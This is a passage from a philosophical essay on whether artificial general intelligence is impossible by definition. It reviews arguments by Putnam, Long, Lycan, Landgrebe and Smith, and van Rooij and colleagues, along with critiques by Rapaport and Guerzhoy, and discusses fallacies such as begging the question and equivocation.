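Putnam's view is more plausible for thinking. If a machine plans, notices its mistakes and corrects them, and we know in detail how it does so, it is harder to say what further fact someone is looking for when they ask whether it really thinks. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) makes a helpful distinction, using C3PO, the talkative robot of the *Star Wars* films. We can decide to use "means what it says" so that it requires feelings. But we can't decide how words get their meanings, which they do from their place in a complex network that relates them to things, so we have to find out whether a robot's words have such a place.

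Where there is a decision to make, Putnam would prefer to call robots like Oscar conscious, because discriminating between soft and hard bodies seems to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. But we know that skin colour makes no difference to whether a person feels pain, and Ziff's defenders dispute that the same is true of hardware. With "thinking" it seems more useful to ask what people will infer from the word. If they expect a machine that "thinks" to cope with unfamiliar problems, and it does, the word is informative. It may mislead them if they also expect the machine to suffer when someone switches it off, so they need to know whether the speaker means that it can solve problems or that it can suffer.

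It is also doubtful whether anyone decides such things. In a remark that *Human Beings and Automatons* quotes, Wittgenstein asks what information we would give someone by telling them that a friend isn't an automaton. He describes his attitude towards the friend as "an attitude towards a soul", rather than an opinion that the friend has one. Putnam's commentator at the 1964 symposium began from the same passage and thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". The commentator allowed that we might helplessly accept a robot as one of us if it talked to us incessantly, but said that this would not be a considered decision. Robert Sparrow argues in *Can machines be people* that our concepts of life and death are tied to grief, remorse and the sense that each person is irreplaceable. On his view, these concepts could extend to machines only if people found that it made sense to grieve for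 one, and a new dictionary definition would not achieve that.

Putnam's conclusion also applies only to machines with a fully human psychology. We would need a separate argument for a language model that writes well about anger but lacks the states that anger involves in us.

### Does a thinker need needs?

Later defenders of the connection between mind and life rely less on what sounds odd to say. In *Men, minds and machines* (1990), the Wittgenstein commentator P. M. S. Hacker maintains that many expressions apply literally or primarily only to human beings and creatures that behave like them. John Cook, whose reading of Wittgenstein Long discusses, gives as a reason that we learn words for sensations together with their natural expression, such as crying out or flinching. He concludes that a sensation is a state of a living organism, not an object that could be inside a stone or a cooking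 pot.

Long also argues that life gives animals interests of their own, which come from their growth, hunger and the dangers they face. We understand a fly's wriggling as an attempt to escape because we know what flies need and avoid. An engineer can program a robot to scream and run from a pit bull, but Long asks what the point of its fear would be if it can neither suffer nor die. We could also program it to recharge itself and turn aggressive when someone prevents it, but in his view, keeping the robot running would still be our concern and not the robot's.

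Lycan replies that a purpose counts as one whether nature or an engineer supplied it. His imagined android, Harry, behaves in every situation as a talented human adult might, and Harry's program changes with experience. Lycan adds that we don't need to know what is inside other people to see that they are in pain. A child who knows no biology is about as justified as an adult in saying that someone is in pain. Long answers that an actor can reproduce grief without feeling it, so similar behaviour may not be evidence of the same mental state. But we can check that an actor isn't grieving offstage, whereas Harry, as Lycan describes him, behaves like a human all the time.

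Another of Lycan's cases is a stronger challenge to Long. A virus attacks Henrietta's nervous system, and surgeons replace her neurons one by one with microchips that do the same work. Her personality, her poetry and her reports of what she feels stay the same throughout. Long once held that she would stop having mental states when her brain counted as dead. In 2010 he was less sure, and he allowed that if the rest of her body remained alive, she might count as a living organism and keep her mental states. That is a large concession, because Henrietta would then be thinking with an electronic brain. Long would treat the result as an android, with no real interest in food, friends or death, only if the surgeons replaced her other organs too. It seems strange that replacing those organs would end her mental states if replacing every neuron had not.

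Long could still be right that only something with needs of its own can have feelings. But this is a claim about what minds depend on, and he supports it with arguments about animals, motives and evolution. Someone could dispute it without misunderstanding any English word.

Even the usage is less settled than a definitional argument requires. Hanfling and Long, both competent speakers of English, disagree about what they would say in a case Hanfling imagines, where Edward, a respected colleague of many years, reveals that he is artificial. Hanfling thinks we would not take back everything we had said about Edward's feelings. Long thinks we might take some of it back once Edward had proved his claim by letting us dismantle him.

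People now disagree in the same way about machines that exist. Brockless, in *Thought, Consciousness, Brains and Machines*, observes that we don't credit machines with thought even when their computations are far more complex than any human could carry out. Blaise Agüera y Arcas reports in Long Now's *Life Intelligence Consciousness* that many intellectuals put words such as "intelligence" and "understanding" in air quotes when they talk about AI, much as Putnam did with Oscar. He thinks that the quotes should go, and that a growing number of ordinary people agree, while experts are more divided. Chen and colleagues go further in the commentary that Daily Nous discusses, and conclude that by reasonable standards some present systems are generally intelligent. Loose talk proves little, since we also say that dolls think, but the writers who apply these words to AI mean them literally and have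 given their reasons, so an accurate report of current usage would have to record a dispute.

### From feeling to general intelligence

Ziff's main conclusion was that robots can't have feelings. To conclude that they can't have general intelligence, a defender needs a further premise, such as that nothing can be intelligent unless it feels. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg came close to supplying one when he discussed ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking key words out of what people typed and turning them into questions. Rosenberg thought that ELIZA understood nothing, but that its deeper fault was that it couldn't care. A human therapist speaks for reasons and wants to help, while ELIZA had no goals. He concluded that a truly intelligent computer would have to be self-interested as well as able to talk.

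But Rosenberg wrote that computers do not "(yet)" have needs and interests, and he believed that a rational machine was possible. So his premise rules out machine intelligence only if we add Long's claim that nothing non-living can have interests. The premise is also open to doubt. Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001* describes the computer Hal as untouched by "the lusts and passions of organic life" but able to think by any sensible definition of the word. Readers don't find this description contradictory, even if Clarke was wrong about what is possible.

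Ziff extended his argument from feeling to reasoning, but he accepted that robots could calculate, take things and voice apologies. Gubrud's original definition of AGI requires reasoning but not consciousness. If Ziff's robots calculated well enough to run a mine or command an army, his followers could object to the word "reason" in that definition. They would then need another word for what the robots did, but the robots could still run the mine without human staff.

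## Do the published impossibility proofs depend on how AGI is defined?

Ziff argued from the meanings of English words and didn't claim to have proved a theorem. Two more recent arguments appeal to mathematics. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith conclude in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025) that AGI is mathematically impossible. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal proof that no method could learn to produce human-like behaviour in a realistic amount of time. If the mathematics holds however AGI is defined, changing the definition doesn't answer these arguments.

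### Landgrebe and Smith's argument in eight steps

A critical review by Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reduces the book to eight steps. Rapaport is a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. Sorted into definitions, mathematics and empirical claims, his steps are:

1. AI is the application of mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain. (Definition)
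2. The human brain is a complex system. (Empirical claim, once "complex system" has a meaning)
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. (Offered as an empirical claim)
4. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in a way that predicts what they do. (Offered as mathematics)
5. So nobody can engineer a machine as intelligent as a human, or more so. (Inference from 2, 3 and 4)
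6. So AGI is impossible. (Inference from 5, if AGI by definition is at least as intelligent as a human)
7. So AGI with greater powers than a human is impossible. (Inference from 6)
8. So the Singularity, the point at which machines would overtake human intelligence, is impossible. (Inference from 7)

The book also assumes that emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. With that assumption, the argument is valid. Step 1 contributes little to it, and most people who use the term "AGI" would accept the definition in step 6. The argument therefore depends on steps 2, 3 and 4, and on what "complex system" and "emulate" mean in them.

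### Complex systems and a losing bet

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. The parts of a complex system affect each other, several forces act on it at once, and it exchanges energy with its surroundings. Its behaviour depends on context, and it has no fixed set of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith think human intelligence comes from one such system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.

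Their formal argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average along a single path, (1/T)∫₀ᵀ X(t)dt, approaches its average across many parallel copies, E[X], as the time T grows. Throwing a fair die is ergodic, because one person who throws it 6,000 times will get about the same average as 6,000 people who throw it once each.

As an example of a process that isn't ergodic, they use a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. Many people each start with £100 and toss a coin every round. Heads multiplies a player's money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The mean of these factors is 1.05, so the group's expected wealth grows by 5% a round and reaches about £265 per player after 20 rounds. But a player who gets one head and one tail goes from £100 to £90, a growth factor of √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949, per round. A player with ten heads and ten tails therefore ends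 up with about £35. A few very lucky players keep the average high. About one in a million gets 20 heads in a row and finishes with more than £330,000.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. Developers train a model to minimise the average error between its answers and the right answers on past examples. This average reliably predicts later errors only if later examples come from the same distribution. Human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can adequately sample what a machine would have to deal with.

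That conclusion is too strong. A trained model may keep working when the distribution changes, though this isn't guaranteed. The same is true of people. A doctor who qualified in 2015 had never seen a case of Covid-19, but much of what she knew about lungs and infections still applied in 2020.

The gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, since a few lines of arithmetic give the probability of every outcome. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example is simple and doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think can't be modelled as if they had regular, recurring patterns. So their argument depends on a lack of patterns, not on non-ergodicity alone. Whether human behaviour has enough patterns for a machine to learn from is an empirical question.

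They also count all organisms and all inanimate nature as complex systems. Their everyday example is a bottle of water, whose particles move ergodically until someone heats or shakes it. Yet engineers design pumps and pipes for moving water. Rapaport reports an engineer's comment that nobody ever has a perfect model of anything, so you ask how much accuracy the job requires and design for that.

### When "complex" means "unpredictable"

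The book describes complex systems as ones that people can't model well enough to make predictions that technology can rely on. Rapaport observes that this makes them impossible to model predictively "almost by definition". That makes step 4 nearly certain but step 2 much harder to establish. To show that the brain is a complex system, we would have to show that nobody could model it predictively, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. It wouldn't be enough to point out that the brain's parts interact or that it takes in energy.

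The physical features that Landgrebe and Smith list in 2026 avoid this circularity. The brain clearly has most of them, so step 2 seems well supported. But step 4 now requires a proof that nobody could adequately model any system with those features. Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek, whose textbook on complex systems the book cites, take the opposite view and call complex systems "algorithmic".

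According to Rapaport, the book claims to have a priori reasons for its thesis, meaning reasons that come from mathematics alone. Its example of such an impossibility is the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop, because the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no proof of this kind in the book. He distinguishes the claim that no known mathematical method can model complex systems from the claim that no method ever could. Much of the book argues that particular AI projects can't succeed, which at best supports the claim about known methods.

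Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model. But they say a sufficient one would require a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as leaders in the field who have ruled this out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. He also says the book overlooks existing methods. It lists three types of logic that computers can handle, and he names three more, including one that AI researchers at his and Smith's university had studied for about 40 years.

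The book also argues that even an approximate model must fail because its results will deviate exponentially from reality. Errors in weather forecasts grow too, and forecasters deal with this by regularly feeding new measurements into their models. A machine in a conversation could similarly correct itself after each reply.

### Must a human-level machine copy a brain?

The definition of AGI matters most in step 3. The book says that the only way to engineer technology with human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of "the human neurocognitive system". In Rapaport's terms, one system simulates another if it computes the same results by any method, and emulates it if it also computes them in the same way, perhaps with the same algorithm. If a child adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and a computer multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result, both get 5,050, so the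 computer simulates the child's addition but does not emulate it.

The book defines emulation as imitating the behaviour of an entity, which could mean matching only its results or matching its inner workings too. If only the results have to match, step 3 is plausible, because a machine can't be at the human level unless it can do what humans do. But then its builders may not need a predictive model of the brain, in which case it doesn't matter whether one is possible. If the inner workings have to match as well, a model of the brain is essential, but step 3 becomes doubtful. Deep Blue's engineers built a machine that beat Kasparov without needing to predict his moves or know how his neurons produced them. General intelligence might differ from chess in this respect, but someone would have to show that it does.

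Rapaport notices that the book moves from "brain" to "neurocognitive system" and then to "intelligence" as if these were the same thing. The book rejects other routes to AGI because they don't emulate human intelligence. If intelligence is the working of a human brain, nothing that works differently can have it, and step 3 is true by definition. This is the version of the identity definition that requires an exact emulation. But if intelligence is something brains produce, other things might produce it too. Rapaport thinks AI research is partly an attempt to find out whether they can.

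The book's argument that nobody can engineer life also relies partly on a definition. The book says that a machine, "as this term is generally understood", is inanimate and does not consist of living cells. Ziff said much the same about robots, but the general understanding of a word can change. Rapaport recalls that people once practically defined machines as things that don't think, which made "thinking machine" seem like a contradiction.

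Rapaport compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder can be long enough. Even if no ladder can be long enough, people have reached the moon by rocket.

The book sets an extremely high standard even for a machine that only simulates human abilities. It says that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers don't have that reliability, so Rapaport would ask instead whether the cars cause fewer serious accidents in total. He also thinks that every model of the world is partial, including a person's own, and that a creature that tried to take everything in could not act.

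### The worm and the conversation

An earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019), gives a reason to begin a definition of AGI with humans. Landgrebe and Smith object that Pennachin and Goertzel's definition of intelligence, roughly the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, would make the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* intelligent. The worm is one millimetre long and has 302 neurons, but it reproduces sexually, which is a complex goal, in a compost heap, which is a complex environment.

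This is a fair objection if the definition is meant to separate intelligent things from unintelligent ones. Someone who measures intelligence by degrees could accept the result and give the worm a very low score. The objection is also no reason to require a human brain, because a definition that requires a machine to do almost every cognitive task an educated adult can do would also exclude the worm.

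Landgrebe and Smith choose a single human ability, conversation, and make it a necessary condition of AGI. Their 2019 argument is:

1. There can be no mathematical models of the kind of behaviour that occurs in human dialogue. (Offered as mathematics)
2. So there can be no computer programs that implement such models. (Inference from 1)
3. Nothing is AGI unless it can emulate human dialogue. (Definition)
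4. So there can be no AGI. (Inference from 2 and 3)

They support the definition mainly by considering what AGI would be useful for. A robot that moved goods would have to understand warnings and instructions, even if all it could say was "Yes, master". A machine that processed insurance claims would have to understand what people had written. Only a machine whose job was to communicate, such as one that answered customers' calls, would need full dialogue. These are good reasons to want AGI to understand language, but a machine could be less useful without being less intelligent. A machine that read every physics paper and wrote better ones would be very intelligent even if it couldn't hold a telephone conversation.

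Landgrebe and Smith give three reasons for the claim about models. The first is that dialogue doesn't meet the conditions of any known type of mathematical model. One condition they have in mind is the Markov property, which a process has if its next state depends only on its present one. Dialogue lacks it, since a remark can refer to something said an hour earlier. The second reason is that dialogue varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough data to train a machine. The third is that much of what speakers mean is implicit, so it can't all be recovered from their words.

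In 2019 they could write that nothing close to dialogue emulation existed, after half a century of attempts from ELIZA to Siri and Alexa. They expected machines to manage only restricted conversations, such as booking travel. Language models can now discuss a tax return, a poem and a sore knee in one conversation. A language model computes each next word from thousands of earlier ones, so it doesn't have to treat dialogue as if only the last word mattered. It can also reply sensibly in a conversation it hasn't seen before.

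According to the book, nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation as a whole. By 2023 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond this way, though he added that it did not understand what it was saying.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a machine can answer ordinary questions fluently without mastering dialogue "in its full generality", the standard in their 2019 abstract. They may be right, particularly about long conversations or ones that depend on tone and shared history. But the standard can't be that a speaker never fails. Rapaport notes that people, too, miss puns and respond to urgent cries for help with routine questions, which are two of the book's examples of failure. It also wouldn't help Landgrebe and Smith much to say that chatbots aren't conscious, because in the 2019 paper they set consciousness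 aside and consider only whether machines can interpret complex texts and engage in dialogue.

The book, as Rapaport quotes it, treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. If a chatbot has mastered language, then by that standard AGI already exists. Anyone who denies that a chatbot has mastered language should specify what it would have to be able to do. Those abilities would form a performance test, which machines might pass.

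### Two replies about what computers can represent

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical arguments for the possibility of AGI, neither of which Rapaport had used. One relies on the universal approximation theorem for neural networks, the layered systems of simple calculating units behind today's language models. The theorem guarantees that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin across the whole range. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from events to a person's responses, a large enough network could represent it.

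Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. The theorem also concerns a fixed function on a limited domain, while people live in an open and changing world, so there may be no stable function to approximate. They are right that the theorem doesn't prove that AGI is possible, but this doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

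The other argument, from physics, starts with David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, a claim now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. He had a quantum computer in mind, because ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. The brain is a finite physical system, so a quantum computer could simulate it as accurately as anyone liked.

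Landgrebe and Smith make three replies. First, the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. Second, to apply it to a brain, we would need to know the laws governing the brain's changes, the starting state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles, and the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information, and we can't find these out. Third, they say that even an exact simulation would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and would be no better at predicting an open environment.

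In the reply about particles, Landgrebe and Smith concede that they don't claim a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known". They are materialists, so they don't think that brains contain anything non-physical that a computer would miss. They claim instead that the necessary models are unobtainable in practice. This is very different from the halting problem, where even knowing everything about a program wouldn't produce a general method for deciding whether programs halt. Their claim is closer to what Rapaport called a task so difficult that it might as well be impossible, although they still maintain that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

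People also build things that they can't fully model. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of such engines. According to Rapaport, the book's own examples of systems that resist full mathematical analysis include steam engines and computers, both of which people have built. Parents don't need to know the state of any particles to produce a child with a working brain. Landgrebe and Smith could say that parents don't engineer the child, but a general intelligence can still come into existence this way without anyone having a model of it.

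Their reply about a single path would exclude humans as well. Maria's life is also one path through an open environment, which she can't predict either. If a simulation behaved as Maria would in whatever situations it met, it would be as intelligent as she is, even though it had followed only one path.

Landgrebe and Smith end by defining intelligence as the human brain's capacity to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. Apart from mentioning the brain, this definition describes an ability. It doesn't follow that a machine can't have the same ability, because responding well to a process doesn't always require a model that predicts it. A thermostat responds adequately to the weather without forecasting it. That case is trivial, but it shows that Landgrebe and Smith need the further premise that harder cases require a predictive model. "Without any preparation"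 also seems too strict for people, who need years of upbringing and schooling before they respond adequately to most things.

On a performance-based definition, then, step 3 of the eight-step argument fails unless someone can show that only brain-like systems perform at the human level. There is still a serious worry that a system that learns from past data may become unreliable when circumstances change, and high scores on familiar material won't reveal this. Landgrebe and Smith pursue that worry in the rest of the paper by criticising the tests AI companies rely on, but they accept that flawed tests don't show that AGI is impossible.

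### A proof about learning to behave like a human

van Rooij and colleagues begin from the opposite assumption about computation. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so an algorithm that behaves like a human exists, and they argue that nobody could find it by learning from data within a realistic time. For them AGI is like a flying pig, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called possible in principle.

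They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can take as many samples as she likes from a distribution D of pairs, each consisting of a situation and something that humans might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation s is a string of n zeros and ones. B is the set of all the behaviours available, and B_s is the set of those that a human might display in s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

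Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of picking behaviours at random. If a human might give 4 of 100 possible replies to a greeting, the fraction is 4%. A only has to do slightly better, by a margin ε(n) that can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, and her probability of success, δ(n), can shrink in the same way.

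A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. The paper's theorem is that Ingenia's problem is NP-hard. Computer scientists generally believe, but have not proved, that NP-hard problems are intractable.

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each sample pairs a string of n bits with a single bit. We know in advance that either some efficient program of limited size always predicts the single bit correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this problem is intractable.

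Suppose a tractable method M could solve Ingenia's problem. We could give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each bit as the behaviour to learn. We would run M several times, test the resulting programs on new samples and keep the best one. If it did better than chance, we would answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. With enough runs and tests, this procedure would very probably give the right answer while remaining tractable. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so M cannot exist.

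van Rooij and colleagues draw strong conclusions from this. They think that any AI system built in the next few decades or so will be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately, however impressive it looks. If an AI system seems very human-like to you, they write, you aren't testing it critically enough.

### Which behaviour does the machine have to learn?

The paper defines its target by human behaviour, and treats "human-like" and "human-level" as alternatives. Ingenia's program has to do something that a human might do. It doesn't have to work like a human inside or perform as well as one, so the target doesn't quite fit either term. If the imaginary machine in the warehouse, which does better than experts at everything, proved a theorem that no human can prove, its answer might lie outside B_s and count as a failure, while an arithmetic mistake that people often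 make would count as a success.

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues doesn't depend on the target being human. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that their paper uses D in two ways. When it introduces Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof, D can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. The learning method M has to work on Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that van Rooij and colleagues describe as having no special connection to human cognition. They have therefore proved that no tractable method can learn from every distribution of this kind, but they haven't shown that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

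A proof that a problem is hard in general doesn't show that every case of it is hard. Likewise, a proof that no single tool opens every lock a factory could make wouldn't show that nobody can open your front door. Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gives an example from logic. Deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is NP-complete in general, but it is easy if each clause contains only two terms, so we have to look at a particular formula's structure before we call it hard.

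He also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that machines have already learned. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the right labels for photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of images used in AI research, every step goes through as before. The proof would then show that no machine could learn to label those photographs, but neural networks had learned to do so by 2012. In case that success is put down to luck, Guerzhoy offers a simpler task that is certainly learnable, which is to tell images of below-average brightness from brighter ones, using the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 255.

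Human behaviour, like photographs, has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the grammar of some language. A learning method may have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others, that suits a particular structure. Researchers believe that such a bias is why one neural network design learned the photographs in ImageNet so well. Nobody has shown whether a suitable bias exists for human behaviour as a whole.

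The appendix to the proof requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can work for this problem, but the problem is then to learn any function at all from examples, and computer scientists had known since the 1980s that some functions are too hard to learn. He also reports van Rooij's reply that the distributions in the proof are not wholly arbitrary, since an efficient program must be able to sample from them. Human behaviour meets this condition if human thinking is efficient computation, but so do many distributions that no human would produce. In some of these, each behaviour is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can recover it from the output.

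A better defence might start from van Rooij and colleagues' passing claim that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Someone could compute a hash by hand, so human behaviour would include some hashes. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include the person's written working, the task may become much easier to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, failing to predict the result isn't interesting. Another problem is that the paper only requires Ingenia's program to beat chance across all situations, so the program could get every hash wrong and still succeed if it did well enough in ordinary conversation.

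That low standard also makes the practical conclusion hard to believe. Language models learn to predict the next word of text that people have written, and they are right far more often than they would be if they chose words at random. This counts against the claim that existing systems fail to match human behaviour even approximately. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how the difficulty grows as situations get longer.

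The paper is more convincing when it criticises people who say that AGI is inevitable. To be sure of success, we would need a method known to find a human-like program in a realistic time, and no one has produced such a method. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

A performance-based definition would change Ingenia's target from what humans might do to what solves a problem well. The same proof would apply, because it never used the fact that the behaviour was human, but it would have the same gap. It would show that no tractable method can learn everything an efficient process could generate. General intelligence doesn't require that, since people can't do it either. An educated adult who has never learned to break a hash function still has general intelligence.

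## Why is the definition said to beg the question?

Landgrebe and Smith, like van Rooij and colleagues, give reasons to think that machines will fall short of people. Someone who simply defines AGI as a human being gives no such reason, and critics often reply that the definition begs the question. Logicians use that phrase for a fault Aristotle described, which is to assume what the other side doubts, though in everyday English it usually means "that makes me want to ask".

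### A fault that valid arguments can have

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example of begging the question from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately. Someone argues that unlimited freedom of speech is always good for the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone be perfectly free to express their sentiments. The reason only restates the conclusion.

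Another of its examples, closer to the argument about AGI, is the claim that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering human beings. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether capital punishment is murder or justified killing. By calling it murder, the arguer is "smuggling in as settled a question that remains open".

Both arguments are valid, but it can seem that every valid argument begs the question, because its conclusion never goes beyond its premises. If all men are mortal and the Duke of Wellington is a man, then the Duke is mortal, but anyone who says that all men are mortal seems to have included the Duke already. John Stuart Mill pressed this point in 1843.

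We can often have reasons to believe a premise before we've made up our minds about the conclusion. The Duke of Wellington was still alive in 1843, but people had plenty of evidence from other men's deaths that all men die, and could conclude that he would too. Similarly, a visitor who reads that a museum closes on Mondays, and then realises that today is Monday, can work out that it's closed without walking there. By contrast, *Question-Begging Arguments* (2019) gives the argument "Plato is dead, so Plato is dead." The premise is true and the conclusion follows from it, but someone who wasn't sure whether Plato was dead would have no more reason to accept the premise than the conclusion. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats begging the question as an epistemic fault, one that concerns our reasons for belief, rather than a logical one.

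Suppose Nadia isn't sure whether a machine could have general intelligence. The argument from the identity definition starts from the premise that anything that is AGI is a human being. She knows that machines aren't human, so if she accepts this premise, she must also accept that no machine could be AGI. But she was wondering whether anything other than a human could be generally intelligent, and the premise rules that out without giving her a reason.

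Whether an argument begs the question may depend on who hears it. In *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, Ritola (2009) distinguishes an objective explanation of the fault, based on how an argument's propositions support each other, from a subjective one. If what matters is what a particular person already believes, the argument begs the question against Nadia but not against a neurologist whose research has convinced her that only a living human brain can support general intelligence. But the support for the conclusion would then come entirely from the neurologist's evidence, which she could present to Nadia without mentioning a definition.

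### The critic's dilemma

A critic can turn this complaint into a dilemma by asking whether the identity definition is a stipulation or a description of how people use the term.

Anyone may reserve the term "AGI" for human beings and conclude that no machine is AGI. British law similarly reserves the name "champagne" for sparkling wine from the Champagne region of France, so a wine made in Sussex can't be champagne, however good it is. This gives winemakers in Sussex no reason to give up, since they are trying to make good sparkling wine. OpenAI's charter, as Scientific American quotes it, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could do that without being human, so the conclusion that no machine is AGI gives OpenAI no reason to think that its project will fail.

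If the definition is meant to report what people in the field are trying to build, it is false. An accurate report would matter to OpenAI, but Gubrud, Goertzel, and Chen and colleagues all describe general intelligence by what a system can do. Even Subasioglu and Subasioglu, who want a machine organised like a human mind, don't require it to be alive. Some people do use "AGI" for something that has to be alive or conscious, but the companies that say they are building AGI don't mean that.

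A defender could try to escape the dilemma by saying that the definition describes what general intelligence really is. Chemists discovered by experiment that water is H₂O, rather than stipulating it or asking people how they used the word "water". General intelligence could likewise turn out to be something that only human organisms have. This is a respectable position, but a defender would need evidence for it, as the chemists had for theirs.

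### From a definition to a forecast

The conclusion does the most damage when people use it to predict what machines will be able to do. Imagine a translator who worries about her job, reads that AGI is impossible by definition and stops worrying. Her reasoning might go like this:

1. AGI is impossible.
2. If AGI is impossible, people will always do some cognitive work better than any machine.
3. So people will always do some cognitive work better than any machine.

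If "AGI" means a human being, we can grant premise 1, but premise 2 has no support, because a machine that isn't human might still do all the work. If "AGI" means a machine that does all cognitive work as well as people do, premise 2 is fine, but nobody has shown that premise 1 is true. The argument seems to succeed only because "AGI" changes meaning halfway through. Logicians call this equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a mock proof that death is happiness, because each is "the end of life". Death is the end of life because life stops there, while happiness is the end of life in the sense of its purpose. Even if the conclusion about cognitive work were true, the work in which people kept their lead might not be translation.

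Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, discusses a similar mistake in *Arguing "By Definition"*. Suppose we expect Socrates to die if he drinks hemlock, because he is human and humans are mortal. Then we hear that he has been with some herbalists who were trying to make an antidote. We now need to know about the antidote and how hemlock causes paralysis. Insisting that humans are mortal by definition doesn't help, because a definition has no effect on what happens in his body.

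Yudkowsky thinks people usually add "by definition" when someone has given a reason to doubt the ordinary inference. He says he has watched for the phrase for thirteen years, though without keeping real statistics, and calls it one of the most alarming signs of a bad argument outside mathematics. This is only a rule of thumb, and he admits he has seen correct uses, but it fits the translator's case. To decide whether to retrain, she should compare machine translations with her own.

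### Changing a definition to suit the argument

In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson used the term "persuasive definition" for a definition that changes what a word describes but keeps the approval or disapproval that goes with it. One of his examples is the word "culture". People admire a cultured man, meaning one who is widely read and knows about the arts. Someone who finds such people dull announces that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. Listeners who accept this will transfer their admiration to sensitive people, although nobody has given them an argument that sensitivity is better than reading.

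"Intelligence" is also a word of praise, so someone who says that real intelligence is human intelligence may be trying to keep the praise for humans. Conversely, because "AGI" suggests a historic achievement, a company can claim unearned prestige by defining the term as whatever its newest product can do. A persuasive definition isn't always a bad one, but we should ask for a reason, beyond the definition itself, to redirect our attitudes.

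A related fault takes its name from a story by the philosopher Antony Flew. Hamish McDonald, a Scotsman, reads about a sex criminal in Brighton and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a man in Aberdeen who has done worse. Instead of admitting that he was wrong, he says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. The Aberdeen case disproved his first claim, but it cannot disprove the second, because he has made good behaviour part of what it takes to be a Scotsman.

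Someone makes the same move if they say that no machine can understand a story, see a machine answer hard questions about a new story, and then reply that no machine can *truly* understand one. The reply would be fair if they could say what true understanding involves and how to check for it. The argument from the identity definition doesn't have this fault if its defender states the definition at the start, because they haven't changed a claim to avoid a counterexample. It would have the fault if the defender had first challenged machines to pass an exam, and added the requirement of being human only after a machine passed.

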